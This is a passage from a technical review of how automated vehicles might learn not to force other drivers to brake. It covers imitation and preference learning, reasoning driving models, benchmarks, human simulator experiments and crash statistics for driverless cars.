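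For some years researchers did little to check such models. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested the kind of learned driver model that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2016, partly because nobody had validated it before. Driver models also matter when testing finished planners. Jiang and colleagues cite *When Planners Meet Reality*, by Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), as showing that replacing the simulated drivers can change planners' scores.

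A reasonable minimum is to test each planner among several kinds of driver, including kinds its designers didn't use. To check the rule against forcing others to brake, the test would also have to record how hard those drivers braked and, for comparison, how hard they braked when the automated car stayed in its lane.

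## Learning the norm from human driving and human judgements

For each planner in the simulations above, someone had to define inconvenience to other drivers and choose its weight. Developers can instead train a policy on how people drive, or on how people judge the driving they watch, in which case the norm has to come from the data.

### Copying what drivers did

Imitation learning starts from recordings of what a car's sensors received and what its driver did at each moment. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to match the recorded steering, acceleration and braking as closely as possible. If people usually wait when a faster car is 30 m behind in the next lane, a network that copies them accurately will usually wait too.

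Suppose 80% of drivers wait in this situation and 20% pull out, and nothing indicates in advance what a given driver will do. How polite the learned policy is then depends on its training objective and how it chooses actions. A network that samples from the behaviour it has learned will pull out 20% of the time. One that always picks the most likely action will never pull out here, but in a city where 60% of drivers pull out, it always will, making it less polite than the drivers it copied. A network trained to minimise squared error in position will aim for the average, 0.7 m towards a lane 3.5 m away, even though no driver did that.

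Developers can filter bad driving out of the training data, but that removes some of the few recordings of rude lane changes. The policy is then trained on few examples of how to get out of the way after drifting halfway over the line in front of a fast car.

### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also copy braking without learning the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example, in which two networks are trained on recordings of driving. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

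In the recordings, whatever the driver was already braking for causes both the brake light and the braking a moment later. Switching the light on by hand would reveal the mistake of treating it as a reason to brake, since a human driver wouldn't brake in response.

Masking the light isn't enough if the network also receives the car's recent speed. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten readings a second, and the driver brakes for two seconds to let someone in. A policy that repeats the previous reading's action is right 598 times out of 600. It is wrong only when the driver starts braking and when the driver releases the brake. On the road, such a policy would never begin to brake. Waiting before a lane change is even harder to learn, because in a recording it can look the same as not wanting to change lanes.

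De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to train one network with random sets of inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every hypothesis about which inputs matter. To choose between the hypotheses, they ask an expert what to do where the policies disagree, or let the policies drive and compare their rewards. Choosing this way worked better than only hiding inputs at random. However, *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty inputs allow over a million hypotheses. Comparing rewards also makes the result depend again on what the designer chooses to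 reward, because a reward that ignores other drivers' braking can't favour the policy that brakes for their sake.

More recently, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the event that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the indicator light. Developers still design training with this "copycat problem" in mind. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a three-stage method aimed partly at it. The resulting camera-only policy trains in under a day on eight processors and outscored two much larger NVIDIA models in closed-loop simulation, where the policy's actions affect what happens next. These results are good evidence that the training works, but a policy that no longer copies its own past actions can still fail to account for the driver behind.

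### Working out what drivers care about

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of human driving to look for a reward that would explain the drivers' choices. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes the version used at Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks. It gives each possible path a reward R and assumes that people choose paths with probability

P(path) = e^R(path) / sum of e^R over all available paths

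Training adjusts the reward function R to make the recorded paths as probable as possible, and the truck then prefers paths with higher rewards. The truck learns the norm through R, provided R takes account of what happens to other drivers.

Suppose R is −a for each second of delay and −b for each m/s² of braking by the driver behind, and waiting takes 7 seconds. If pulling out would make that driver brake at 1.3 m/s², 80% of people wait. If it would take only 0.3 m/s², 20% wait. The formula then gives

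1.3b − 7a = ln(80/20) = 1.39

0.3b − 7a = ln(20/80) = −1.39

so b is 2.77 and a is 0.32. These drivers accept nearly 9 seconds of delay to spare someone else 1 m/s² of braking. Regulation 157 leaves this exchange rate to the manufacturer, and here it comes from data.

The estimate would be too low if some people pulled out because they hadn't looked. If a tenth of drivers never look, leaving them out raises the figure to over 10 seconds, but recordings of a car's movements don't show who looked. The method also requires predicting how much braking each option would have caused, including the options nobody took, and any error in those predictions affects the weight.

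### Asking people which drive was better

Training on preferences replaces the recorded action with a judgement. People compare two drives, A and B, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, often with

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The developer then trains a policy to achieve a high R, or uses R to rank possible paths. R reflects the norm when people rate a drive lower because it made another driver brake, which they can do only if the clip shows the driver behind.

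The main advantage of human judgements is that people can judge manoeuvres they would never perform. Bagnell reports that Aurora labels virtual tests when expert driving is unavailable or not informative enough. A simulated cut-in can therefore supply an example of inconsiderate driving that considerate drivers don't provide.

Causal confusion can affect the reward too. If every rude clip contains a lane change and every polite one doesn't, a reward that penalises all lane changes will fit the judgements perfectly. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes research that found this kind of error in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons and regardless of how the researchers collected preferences. A simulator could help by producing pairs of clips with the same lane change but different gaps to the car behind. Even then, the reward would reflect what the chosen judges find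 acceptable, which experiments with drivers can measure more directly.

### Models that write out their reasons

If a recording doesn't show why a driver waited, someone can add the reason as a label. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) does this for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera video and text into a written explanation and a path to drive. NVIDIA calls these labels "chain of causation".

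Each labelled example covers two seconds before a decision and six seconds after it. Annotators first watch only the two seconds before the decision and mark whatever might matter. They then watch the rest, discard illegal or unsafe driving, and pick at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list. They then write a reason that refers only to evidence from the first two seconds. This order stops them from explaining a decision by something that hadn't yet happened.

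The dataset has 700,000 video segments, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled most of them by a similar procedure. About a tenth of the data has human-verified labels, which NVIDIA considers essential. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to check the AI-written labels, and those checks agreed with human checks 92% of the time.

Some of the labels could help teach courtesy. The fixed list of labels includes yielding and searching for a gap, and NVIDIA selected clips in which a driver wants to change lanes but has no room. A label can therefore record that the driver is waiting for someone, which may not be clear from the movement alone.

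Other choices are less helpful. The checklist gives priority to the immediate cause, so when a car stops in a queue at a red light, the label records the car ahead as the reason. This is the same but-for problem as in DROID. The labels also record why the automated car acted, while the rule concerns how its actions affect others. NVIDIA's experiments used two forward-facing cameras, so the model had no view of a driver approaching from behind.

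After training on the labels, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations and the driving. An AI critic scored each explanation against its label, and rules checked whether the explanation matched the path. Rewarding only the critic's score raised that score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the match between explanation and path from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for the match raised it to 0.85. The reward for the path covered closeness to the human path, collisions and smoothness, but not braking by other drivers.

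NVIDIA also compared a model that writes reasons with one that outputs only a path, in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each.

| | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes where the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between events | 0.38 km | 0.50 km |
| The same, at-fault encounters only | 0.86 km | 0.87 km |

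The reasoning model stayed on the road more often. The rate of close encounters differed by less than one scene in 75, and the at-fault score hardly changed. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) reports a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the paper that figure is for leaving the road.

These tests can't measure courtesy. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so those behind the automated car couldn't brake for it. If it cut in and the vehicle behind came too close, the at-fault score didn't count the encounter. NVIDIA also excluded events where the car was more than 4 m from the recorded path, and a car that changes lanes when the human driver didn't is already about 3.5 m from that path.

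Two larger releases followed. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 ± 0.10 in the same simulator and Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026, scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes, though the margins overlap. The newer model can use seven cameras, including rear views, which NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* links to safer lane changes and merges. But NVIDIA's published simulator settings for it use four cameras, none facing backwards.

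The main use of these models is to train smaller ones that fit in a car. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* covered reasoning models that run on the car's own computer. KE:SAI's small policy outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, so a high score in this simulator doesn't require a large reasoning model.

### Whether the stated reasons govern the driving

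A model that writes "waiting for the car behind" might be waiting for some other reason. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the written reason, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the camera images the same. To account for sensitivity to wording alone, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

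Rewriting the decision text moved the path by an average of 0.48 m for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.64 m for Alpamayo 1.5, while blanking the cameras moved it by about 3.3 m. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, but the text clearly had some influence and the images had much more.

The researchers also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. When Alpamayo-R1's explanation was that the car would go left or right, the path ended on that side in 59 of 121 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure was 71 of 155. Both results are close to a coin toss. The test may be too harsh on small manoeuvres, because a car that moves left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Still, these explanations are not a reliable guide to what the car is about to do.

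Another model, AutoVLA, produced a path that matched its stated decision in 187 of 202 scenes. But deleting its explanation moved the path more than twice as far as rewriting the decision did. The model produces both the explanation and the path from the same images, so the two can agree without one determining the other.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can identify causes. Its 7,285 questions include whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, compared with 71% for the general model that shares its language backbone. Guessing would score about 46%, but the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, which may explain part of the shortfall. Across 13 models, the scores were almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the recorded path.

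Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal diagram of each scene in the benchmark, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams, most often by demoting something the model had treated as a cause. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have contributed to these errors. NVIDIA's labelling procedure is different, but its AI labellers could make the same kind of mistake.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model understands forced braking. In these diagrams, arrows run from other road users to the automated car, or between other road users, but never from the automated car to anyone else. The benchmark therefore can't represent "our lane change made that driver brake".

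### Fixed limits around learned behaviour

Aurora builds in some rules to address the weaknesses of learning. According to Bagnell, whose account is the developer's own and reports no test results, many times a second the system proposes many possible movements, ranks them and starts on the best. The ranking comes mostly from expert driving and human labels, but some requirements are "invariants", conditions that must always hold. For example, the truck must not leave the roadway or cause one collision to avoid another.

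Bagnell argues mainly from rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Expert drivers may never have encountered one and may respond badly, so copying them is unreliable. It is also "slow, expensive, and error-prone" to learn what engineers can simply design in. But an invariant needs something definite to apply to, so a rule about the roadway requires the system to represent the roadway explicitly.

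The case for end-to-end learning is that these explicit representations discard information. The Alpamayo-R1 paper argues that training one network to turn sensor input into movement removes hand-designed interfaces and lets all its parts improve together as data grows. This could matter for courtesy, because a network that receives the camera images could learn to respond to a driver's wave.

More data may not help much with rare situations, though. In NVIDIA's test, increasing the training set from 100,000 video segments to 500,000 cut the average path error from 1.02 m to 0.88 m, but increasing it to 2 million cut the error only to 0.87 m. The number of training steps stayed the same, so longer training might have reduced the error further. But these averages come mostly from ordinary driving, so they are a poor measure of what a network has learned from a few close cut-ins.

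For the rule against forcing others to brake, combining an invariant with human data seems the better choice. Regulation 157's limit of 3.0 m/s² could be the invariant, and human data could determine how much weight to give its vaguer instruction to aim not to make others slow down. Bagnell's examples of invariants don't include such a limit, and Aurora relies mainly on data to make its trucks predictable and human-like for other road users. Adding the limit would require an explicit estimate of where the driver behind is and how they will react.

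### What benchmark scores miss

Most benchmarks score what happens to the automated car. *Towards learning-based planning* describes three nuPlan tests, each of which can miss forced braking in a different way. The open-loop test only compares the planned path with the one the human drove. In the non-reactive simulation, other vehicles follow their recorded paths and can't brake in response to the automated car. The reactive simulation lets other vehicles brake, but the score doesn't include their braking.

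Newer tests have similar omissions. NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge measures how long a policy can drive without an at-fault incident. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 300 interactive scenarios and a more detailed collision measure. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) does grade gaps and braking, including when another vehicle encroaches on the automated one, but in those encounters the automated vehicle is the one that has to make room.

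Ego2Flow, the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, comes closest because it counts the effects on all the traffic. It fixes the roads and the demand for travel, so researchers can compare policies under the same conditions. It also includes vehicles still waiting to enter the network, so a policy can't improve its score by holding traffic outside. But totals can obscure the effect on one driver. If 200 cars are travelling at 25 m/s for ten minutes and a cut-in sets one driver back 60 m, total distance falls by 0.002%. The score would change noticeably only if the braking spread to many other cars.

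None of these scores isolates how hard a particular driver had to brake because of the automated car, but tools to measure this are becoming available. AlpaGym, NVIDIA's system for training policies in simulation, includes simulated drivers who react and lets developers define their own rewards. NVIDIA lists the usual reward terms as progress, lane keeping, collisions, leaving the road, comfort and distance from a reference path. A developer could add a term for how much harder the driver behind brakes than in a rerun where the automated car stays in its lane. The driver's reaction would still come from a learned traffic model, which could overestimate how readily real drivers make room.

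## Experiments and surveys with human drivers

In some driving simulators, a person drives the other car instead of a learned traffic model. Researchers can then repeat the same merge many times and record exactly how each person brakes. They can also show people a manoeuvre and ask what they think of it, although what people say about a car cutting in front of them may differ from how they drive.

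### Who goes first at a merge

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two lanes became one. Each person watched both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the pedals. They couldn't see or hear each other, and neither had priority. At first they could only watch the cars, which travelled at about 10 m/s (36 km/h). They took control roughly 50 m before the merge point, with instructions to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. If they collided, they had to wait 20 seconds.

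The researchers varied the difference in initial speed, up to 0.8 m/s, and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. The projected headway never exceeded 4 m and the cars were 4.5 m long, so the cars would always collide unless a driver acted. Each pair of drivers drove each of the 11 combinations ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision.

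The starting positions and speeds largely decided who went first. In five of the ten combinations where the two drivers started unequal, the same side went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision. In a sixth there was only one exception. The researchers fitted a formula for the odds that the left-hand driver would go first:

ln(odds) = −0.32 + 1.15 × headway − 3.41 × speed difference

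Headway (in metres) is positive when the left-hand driver is ahead, and speed difference (in m/s) is positive when that driver is faster. A driver with a 4 m headway at equal speed goes first about 99% of the time. If that driver is also 0.8 m/s faster, the figure falls to about 82%. If both cars are due at the merge point together, the slower one must already be closer to it, by about 4 m in this experiment, which helps explain why being faster makes a driver less likely to go first.

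Siebinga and colleagues therefore urge caution about calling recorded drivers "rude" for passing a merging car or "courteous" for letting it in. The cars' initial positions and speeds are a confounder that nobody controls in recorded traffic. The same objection applies to M2I's labels for yielding.

### Both drivers act at once

In most trials, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they gained control. They had apparently formed compatible ideas about who would go first just by watching the cars. Neither driver in these merges waited for the other to move first. This is a problem for planners like the one by Sadigh and colleagues, which choose a movement and predict the human's best response to it.

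Drivers pressed a pedal by a certain amount and held it until something prompted a new decision, so graphs of their speed consist of straight lines with sharp corners. Many driver models assume that people constantly adjust their speed to minimise the squared difference from the speed they want, which would produce curves. A planner based on such a model could mistake a driver who has already decided what to do for one who hasn't noticed the automated vehicle.

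The same team proposed an alternative in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023). Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, and changes the plan when the perceived risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. With thresholds fitted to the 18 participants, the model produced 29 collisions in 990 simulated trials. Its average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m, close to the participants' 4.5 m. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same trials and chose ten other settings by hand, so the comparison doesn't test the model on new drivers.

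The thresholds could also explain why some pairs adjusted unequally. In one pair, the left-hand driver did most of the adjusting while the right-hand driver barely changed speed. In the model, the driver with the lower tolerance for risk acts first, so the other doesn't have to. Neither driver had priority, and the bolder one was following the instruction to keep a steady speed, so the braking alone doesn't show that the bolder driver forced the more nervous one to slow down.

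These merges needed little braking if drivers acted early. Suppose both cars are level at 10 m/s, 50 m from the merge point, and one has to drop 9 m behind the other to allow for a car's length and a 4.5 m gap. The first car reaches the merge point in five seconds, so the second has to brake at 2 × 9 / 5² = 0.72 m/s². If neither driver changes speed for the first 2.5 seconds, the required braking rises to 2.9 m/s², just below the 3.0 m/s² limit in Regulation 157. Uncertainty about who will go first can therefore cause fairly hard braking even when nobody is driving aggressively. In the evenly matched trials, the researchers' estimates imply that pairs needed about 1.6 seconds to get off a collision course.

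Participants were in no danger, and they collided in one of every 35 trials. A commuter who merged twice a day would crash every two or three weeks at that rate. Participants also met the same opponent 110 times and could learn that person's habits, which drivers on a motorway can rarely do.

The recordings are still useful for checking driver models because their starting conditions are known exactly. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) compared them with the driving of two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the same task without being trained on it.

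### When the other car is automated

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested an adapted version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues with twenty people, mostly students and researchers at Delft. Sadigh and colleagues' user study had eight participants. The twenty drivers wore virtual reality headsets and merged on a simulated road with an 80 km/h limit. The researchers told them that another participant would always be driving the other car, but in half the trials it was automated.

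The planner performed about as well as a person by the usual measures. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% of trials between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But there were only 14 collisions in total, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The participants' reactions differed more clearly. They spent significantly longer looking at the automated car than at a human-driven one. They also used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt throughout each drive. By the time the merging car crossed the line, they felt safe less often if it was automated. One participant wrote that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

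Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, without knowing that the colours marked which cars were automated. Seven of them said they responded by driving more cautiously, and five by taking the initiative, for instance by speeding up to merge in front. Neither response requires hard braking, so a courtesy term that counts only braking could miss much of what bothered them. Some of the awkwardness may have come from the simulator set-up, since the researchers had to re-tune the planner's objective for it and the cars had no mirrors.

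Drivers may behave differently if they know that a car is automated. Scarì and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed automated vehicles more closely or accepted shorter gaps, often because they assumed these vehicles were predictable. Drivers might therefore accept a gap from an automated vehicle that they would find rude from a human driver, or find a gap rude that they would accept from a human driver if they have lost trust in automated vehicles.

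*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses another simulator experiment, which tests how people react when an automated car takes their priority at a four-way junction. One version of the car never yields, regardless of who has priority. Another decides whether to yield by imitating recorded encounters between people. The automated car matches the participant's speed on the approach so that both arrive at about the same time. This guarantees a conflict, so the experiment is useful for studying reactions but can't show how often such conflicts would arise in traffic.

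### Judging manoeuvres on video

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, a study for the automated-vehicle developer Motional, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed 65 people pairs of drives through the same scenario and asked which drive in each pair was more reasonable. All 65 reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The participants made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

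The researchers combined these judgements into a score for each drive and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer. The median judge agreed with this answer 84.1% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because each judge's own choices helped determine the answer.

Experts who hadn't seen the judgements wrote a rulebook of 14 ranked rules. It gave the right drive in 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. A simple decision tree trained on the judgements was used for the other 118 pairs, and the two methods together were 78.4% accurate over the whole set. A random forest, a larger learned model that used scores for the same 14 rules, was 82.3% accurate. The table breaks these results down by how much the judges agreed.

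| Share of judges who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 180 | 57% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75% | 83% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 87% | 93% |

Many of the rulebook's errors occurred in pairs where people disagreed with each other, but it was also wrong in 13% of the pairs where nearly everyone agreed. One reason is its strict ranking, in which even a slight breach of a higher rule outweighs a serious breach of a lower one. In one pair, one car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 judges preferred the first car, but the rulebook ranked the second higher.

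The learned models made a more alarming mistake on another pair of drives, one ending in a collision with a pedestrian or other unprotected road user and the other in a collision with a vehicle. Of 34 judges, 29 considered the collision with the vehicle more reasonable, and the rulebook also ranked that drive higher. The random forest and a simpler learned model ranked the other drive higher. For a rule about safety, a fixed ranking therefore has an advantage that average accuracy doesn't reflect.

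One of the 14 rules is almost the same as the one taught to learner drivers. A car breaks it if its failure to yield makes a vehicle with priority change course, even if the two never come close to colliding. However, the other vehicles in the videos followed fixed paths, so the judges could see a car pull out too close to another vehicle but never saw that vehicle brake in response.

### How much braking people accept

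None of these studies tests how hard a driver has to brake for someone else before people object, so they neither support nor contradict the 3.0 m/s² limit as a measure of what drivers tolerate. Some evidence suggests that a single limit would be inadequate anyway, because people also care about who had priority.

Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 British drivers simulated videos of an automated car meeting a human-driven one where there were no traffic signals. Either the automated car had priority, the human driver did, or priority was unclear. The cars' paths either crossed or wove together, and the automated car drove either aggressively or defensively. Participants wanted the automated car to assert its priority when it had it, and to drive defensively when the human driver had priority. When priority was unclear, they generally preferred defensive driving but accepted aggressive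 driving if the paths crossed at low speed.

If people assign responsibility in the same way, they would blame an automated car more for making a driver with priority brake at 2 m/s² than for making a driver without priority brake at 3 m/s². In a lane change, they would presumably want the automated car to hold back for the approaching driver. That is closer to Regulation 157's instruction to aim not to slow the other driver than to routinely making that driver brake at the full 3.0 m/s². But the participants only watched videos, and Helou and colleagues warn that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation.

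A more direct experiment would have an automated car cut in on each participant at several distances, in random order, and ask after each encounter whether it was acceptable. In the running example, a driver who reacts in one second and keeps a 10 m gap has to brake at 1 m/s² if the car cuts in 34 m ahead. The required braking rises to 2 m/s² at 25 m, 3 m/s² at 22 m, and 4 m/s² at 20.5 m. Few people could tell the last two distances apart by eye, so participants would need to feel the braking, in a moving simulator or on a test track. With 100 participants, the share who accepted each level of braking would have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

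Such an experiment would show what people accept from a car they know can't hurt them. It would also need a separate group who hadn't been told the other car was automated.

### What people expect of automated cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops on how the public understands this standard. The researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk.

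Participants tended to define good driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with other road users, rather than by casualty figures. An automated car that rarely crashed but kept making others brake might therefore not meet their standard. They also judged the incidents they discussed harshly, often assuming that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Workshops like these are good for learning people's reasons but can't establish how common a view is, and the researchers recommend a nationally representative survey.

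What people expect to happen on the road can differ from what they think ought to happen. A commuter may expect other drivers to cut in every morning and still think it wrong. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, call these two kinds of expectation empirical and normative. They add a third kind, "furtherance" expectations, about what drivers could do to improve on current practice. For example, an automated car might leave more room than anyone now expects.

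A policy that copies recorded drivers learns the empirical expectation, while judgements like those in *The Reasonable Crowd* come closer to the normative one. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue that good driving should rest on normative expectations that a society broadly shares and a vehicle can physically meet. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure those expectations.

Four of the seven main authors work at Waymo, and their definition gives developers some leeway. It reasonably puts safety first, so courteous driving can never be good if it is unsafe. But safe driving can be good even if it is discourteous, so a car that regularly made other drivers slow down could still qualify as a good driver.

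Existing standards give little practical guidance on courtesy. Under the international standard ISO 39003, automated vehicles should change lanes only into an empty slot and show other road users respect and kindness. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider such principles laudable but too vague to apply. They also warn against carelessly turning expectations into numbers. For example, if insurers charge more for hard braking, drivers may hesitate to brake when they need to avoid a crash.

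*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists courteous, non-threatening driving among the behaviours that experts expect, as a way to gain trust. Gaining trust is a weaker reason for courtesy than fairness to the driver behind, because it doesn't apply when people are unlikely to notice.

Excessive caution can also violate expectations. Wang and colleagues give the example of an automated car that waits a full three seconds at a stop sign, leaving other drivers to wonder why it isn't moving. Zhou, Woodman and Su likewise argue against cars that always yield.

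### Driving cultures

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that a lane change that seems aggressive in one region may be expected and necessary in another. Testing this requires putting drivers from different places in the same situation. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, with 42 pairs of people in Israel and 43 in New York. The two people in each pair wore virtual reality headsets and drove in the same simulated streets. The analysis covers a junction without signs, where the two drivers approached from opposite directions, both had to turn left, and it was unclear who should go first.

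For each group, the researchers estimated how strongly drivers' acceleration and steering responded to the other car's position, and how strongly to their own distance from an ideal path through the junction. They can compare these estimates to see whether drivers in one place pay more attention to each other and less to their own route. The method assumes that responses are roughly proportional to distance. Where that assumption fails, the researchers expect the method to get the direction of a response right but not necessarily its strength, and a limit on braking would depend on the strength.

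Researchers can't randomly assign people to learn to drive in New York, so a difference between the groups could come from age, driving experience or familiarity with virtual reality as well as from local norms. Randomising the encounters within each place doesn't solve this.

A developer could use such data to set a different courtesy weight in each city. But if drivers in a city often cut in, that would show only that people there are used to it. To find out whether they also consider it acceptable, researchers would have to ask them, including the ones who usually have to brake.

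## Automated vehicles on public roads

Drivers who brake for an automated car in ordinary traffic did not agree to take part in an experiment, and hardly anyone asks them about it afterwards. The public record consists mostly of crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. These reports can help establish whether such cars are unusually likely to be hit from behind or sideswiped, though these collisions are a small part of what the rule covers.

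### Who runs into whom

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives the figure as roughly 65% "last year", but the IIHS study covers 2021 to 2024.

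The comparison group is everyone who drove in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the same years, including drunk and distracted drivers. Neither group's mileage includes motorways. The human drivers covered about 222 billion miles and Waymo's vehicles about 50 million.

Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while automated vehicle companies had to report even trivial contact. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Deciding which crashes qualify is subjective, but the researchers kept the doubtful cases, which makes Waymo look worse.

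| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The first two rows cover rear-end crashes between two vehicles. The two human rates are equal because each crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 13 times, while Waymos hit the vehicle in front twice. This imbalance mainly reflects how rarely Waymos run into anyone, rather than too much braking. At the human rate, other drivers would have hit Waymos from behind about 22 times in 50 million miles.

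The study therefore gives no sign that Waymo's braking causes an unusual number of rear-end crashes. It also doesn't establish that other drivers hit Waymos less often, because the interval includes a ratio of 1. The roads differed too, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271 million miles, up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. They had 12 "lateral" crashes between vehicles with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the 68 expected; this is the closest category to lane changes. Front-to-rear crashes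 make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

None of these figures isolates lane changes by the automated car. In a sideswipe, the other vehicle may be the one that moved over. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all reporting companies with a national sample of crashes involving human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stopped in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. If an automated car cuts in and the driver behind runs into it, the crash may count as front-to-rear. The low lateral figure is good news about safety, but it is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars cut in.

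### Braking for no good reason

The driver behind is usually legally at fault in a rear-end crash, but sometimes the crash would not have happened if the car in front had not braked needlessly. Teoh and colleagues tried to identify such cases. Among 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes involving any company's automated cars, the automated car ran into another vehicle in three (about 6%), and the researchers judged it the likely main contributor in seven (13%). So in at least four crashes, the automated car was probably the main contributor even though it did not run into the vehicle ahead.

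*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports of 78 crashes involving its driverless vehicles between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, according to the article, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of those 48, so needless braking is an unlikely explanation for them. Needless braking is a more plausible factor in the 13 where the Waymo was moving and the six where it was yielding.

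In a couple of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. In one, Waymo attributed the stop to a "potential nearby emergency vehicle". In another, the car began to move, stopped again and put on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason.

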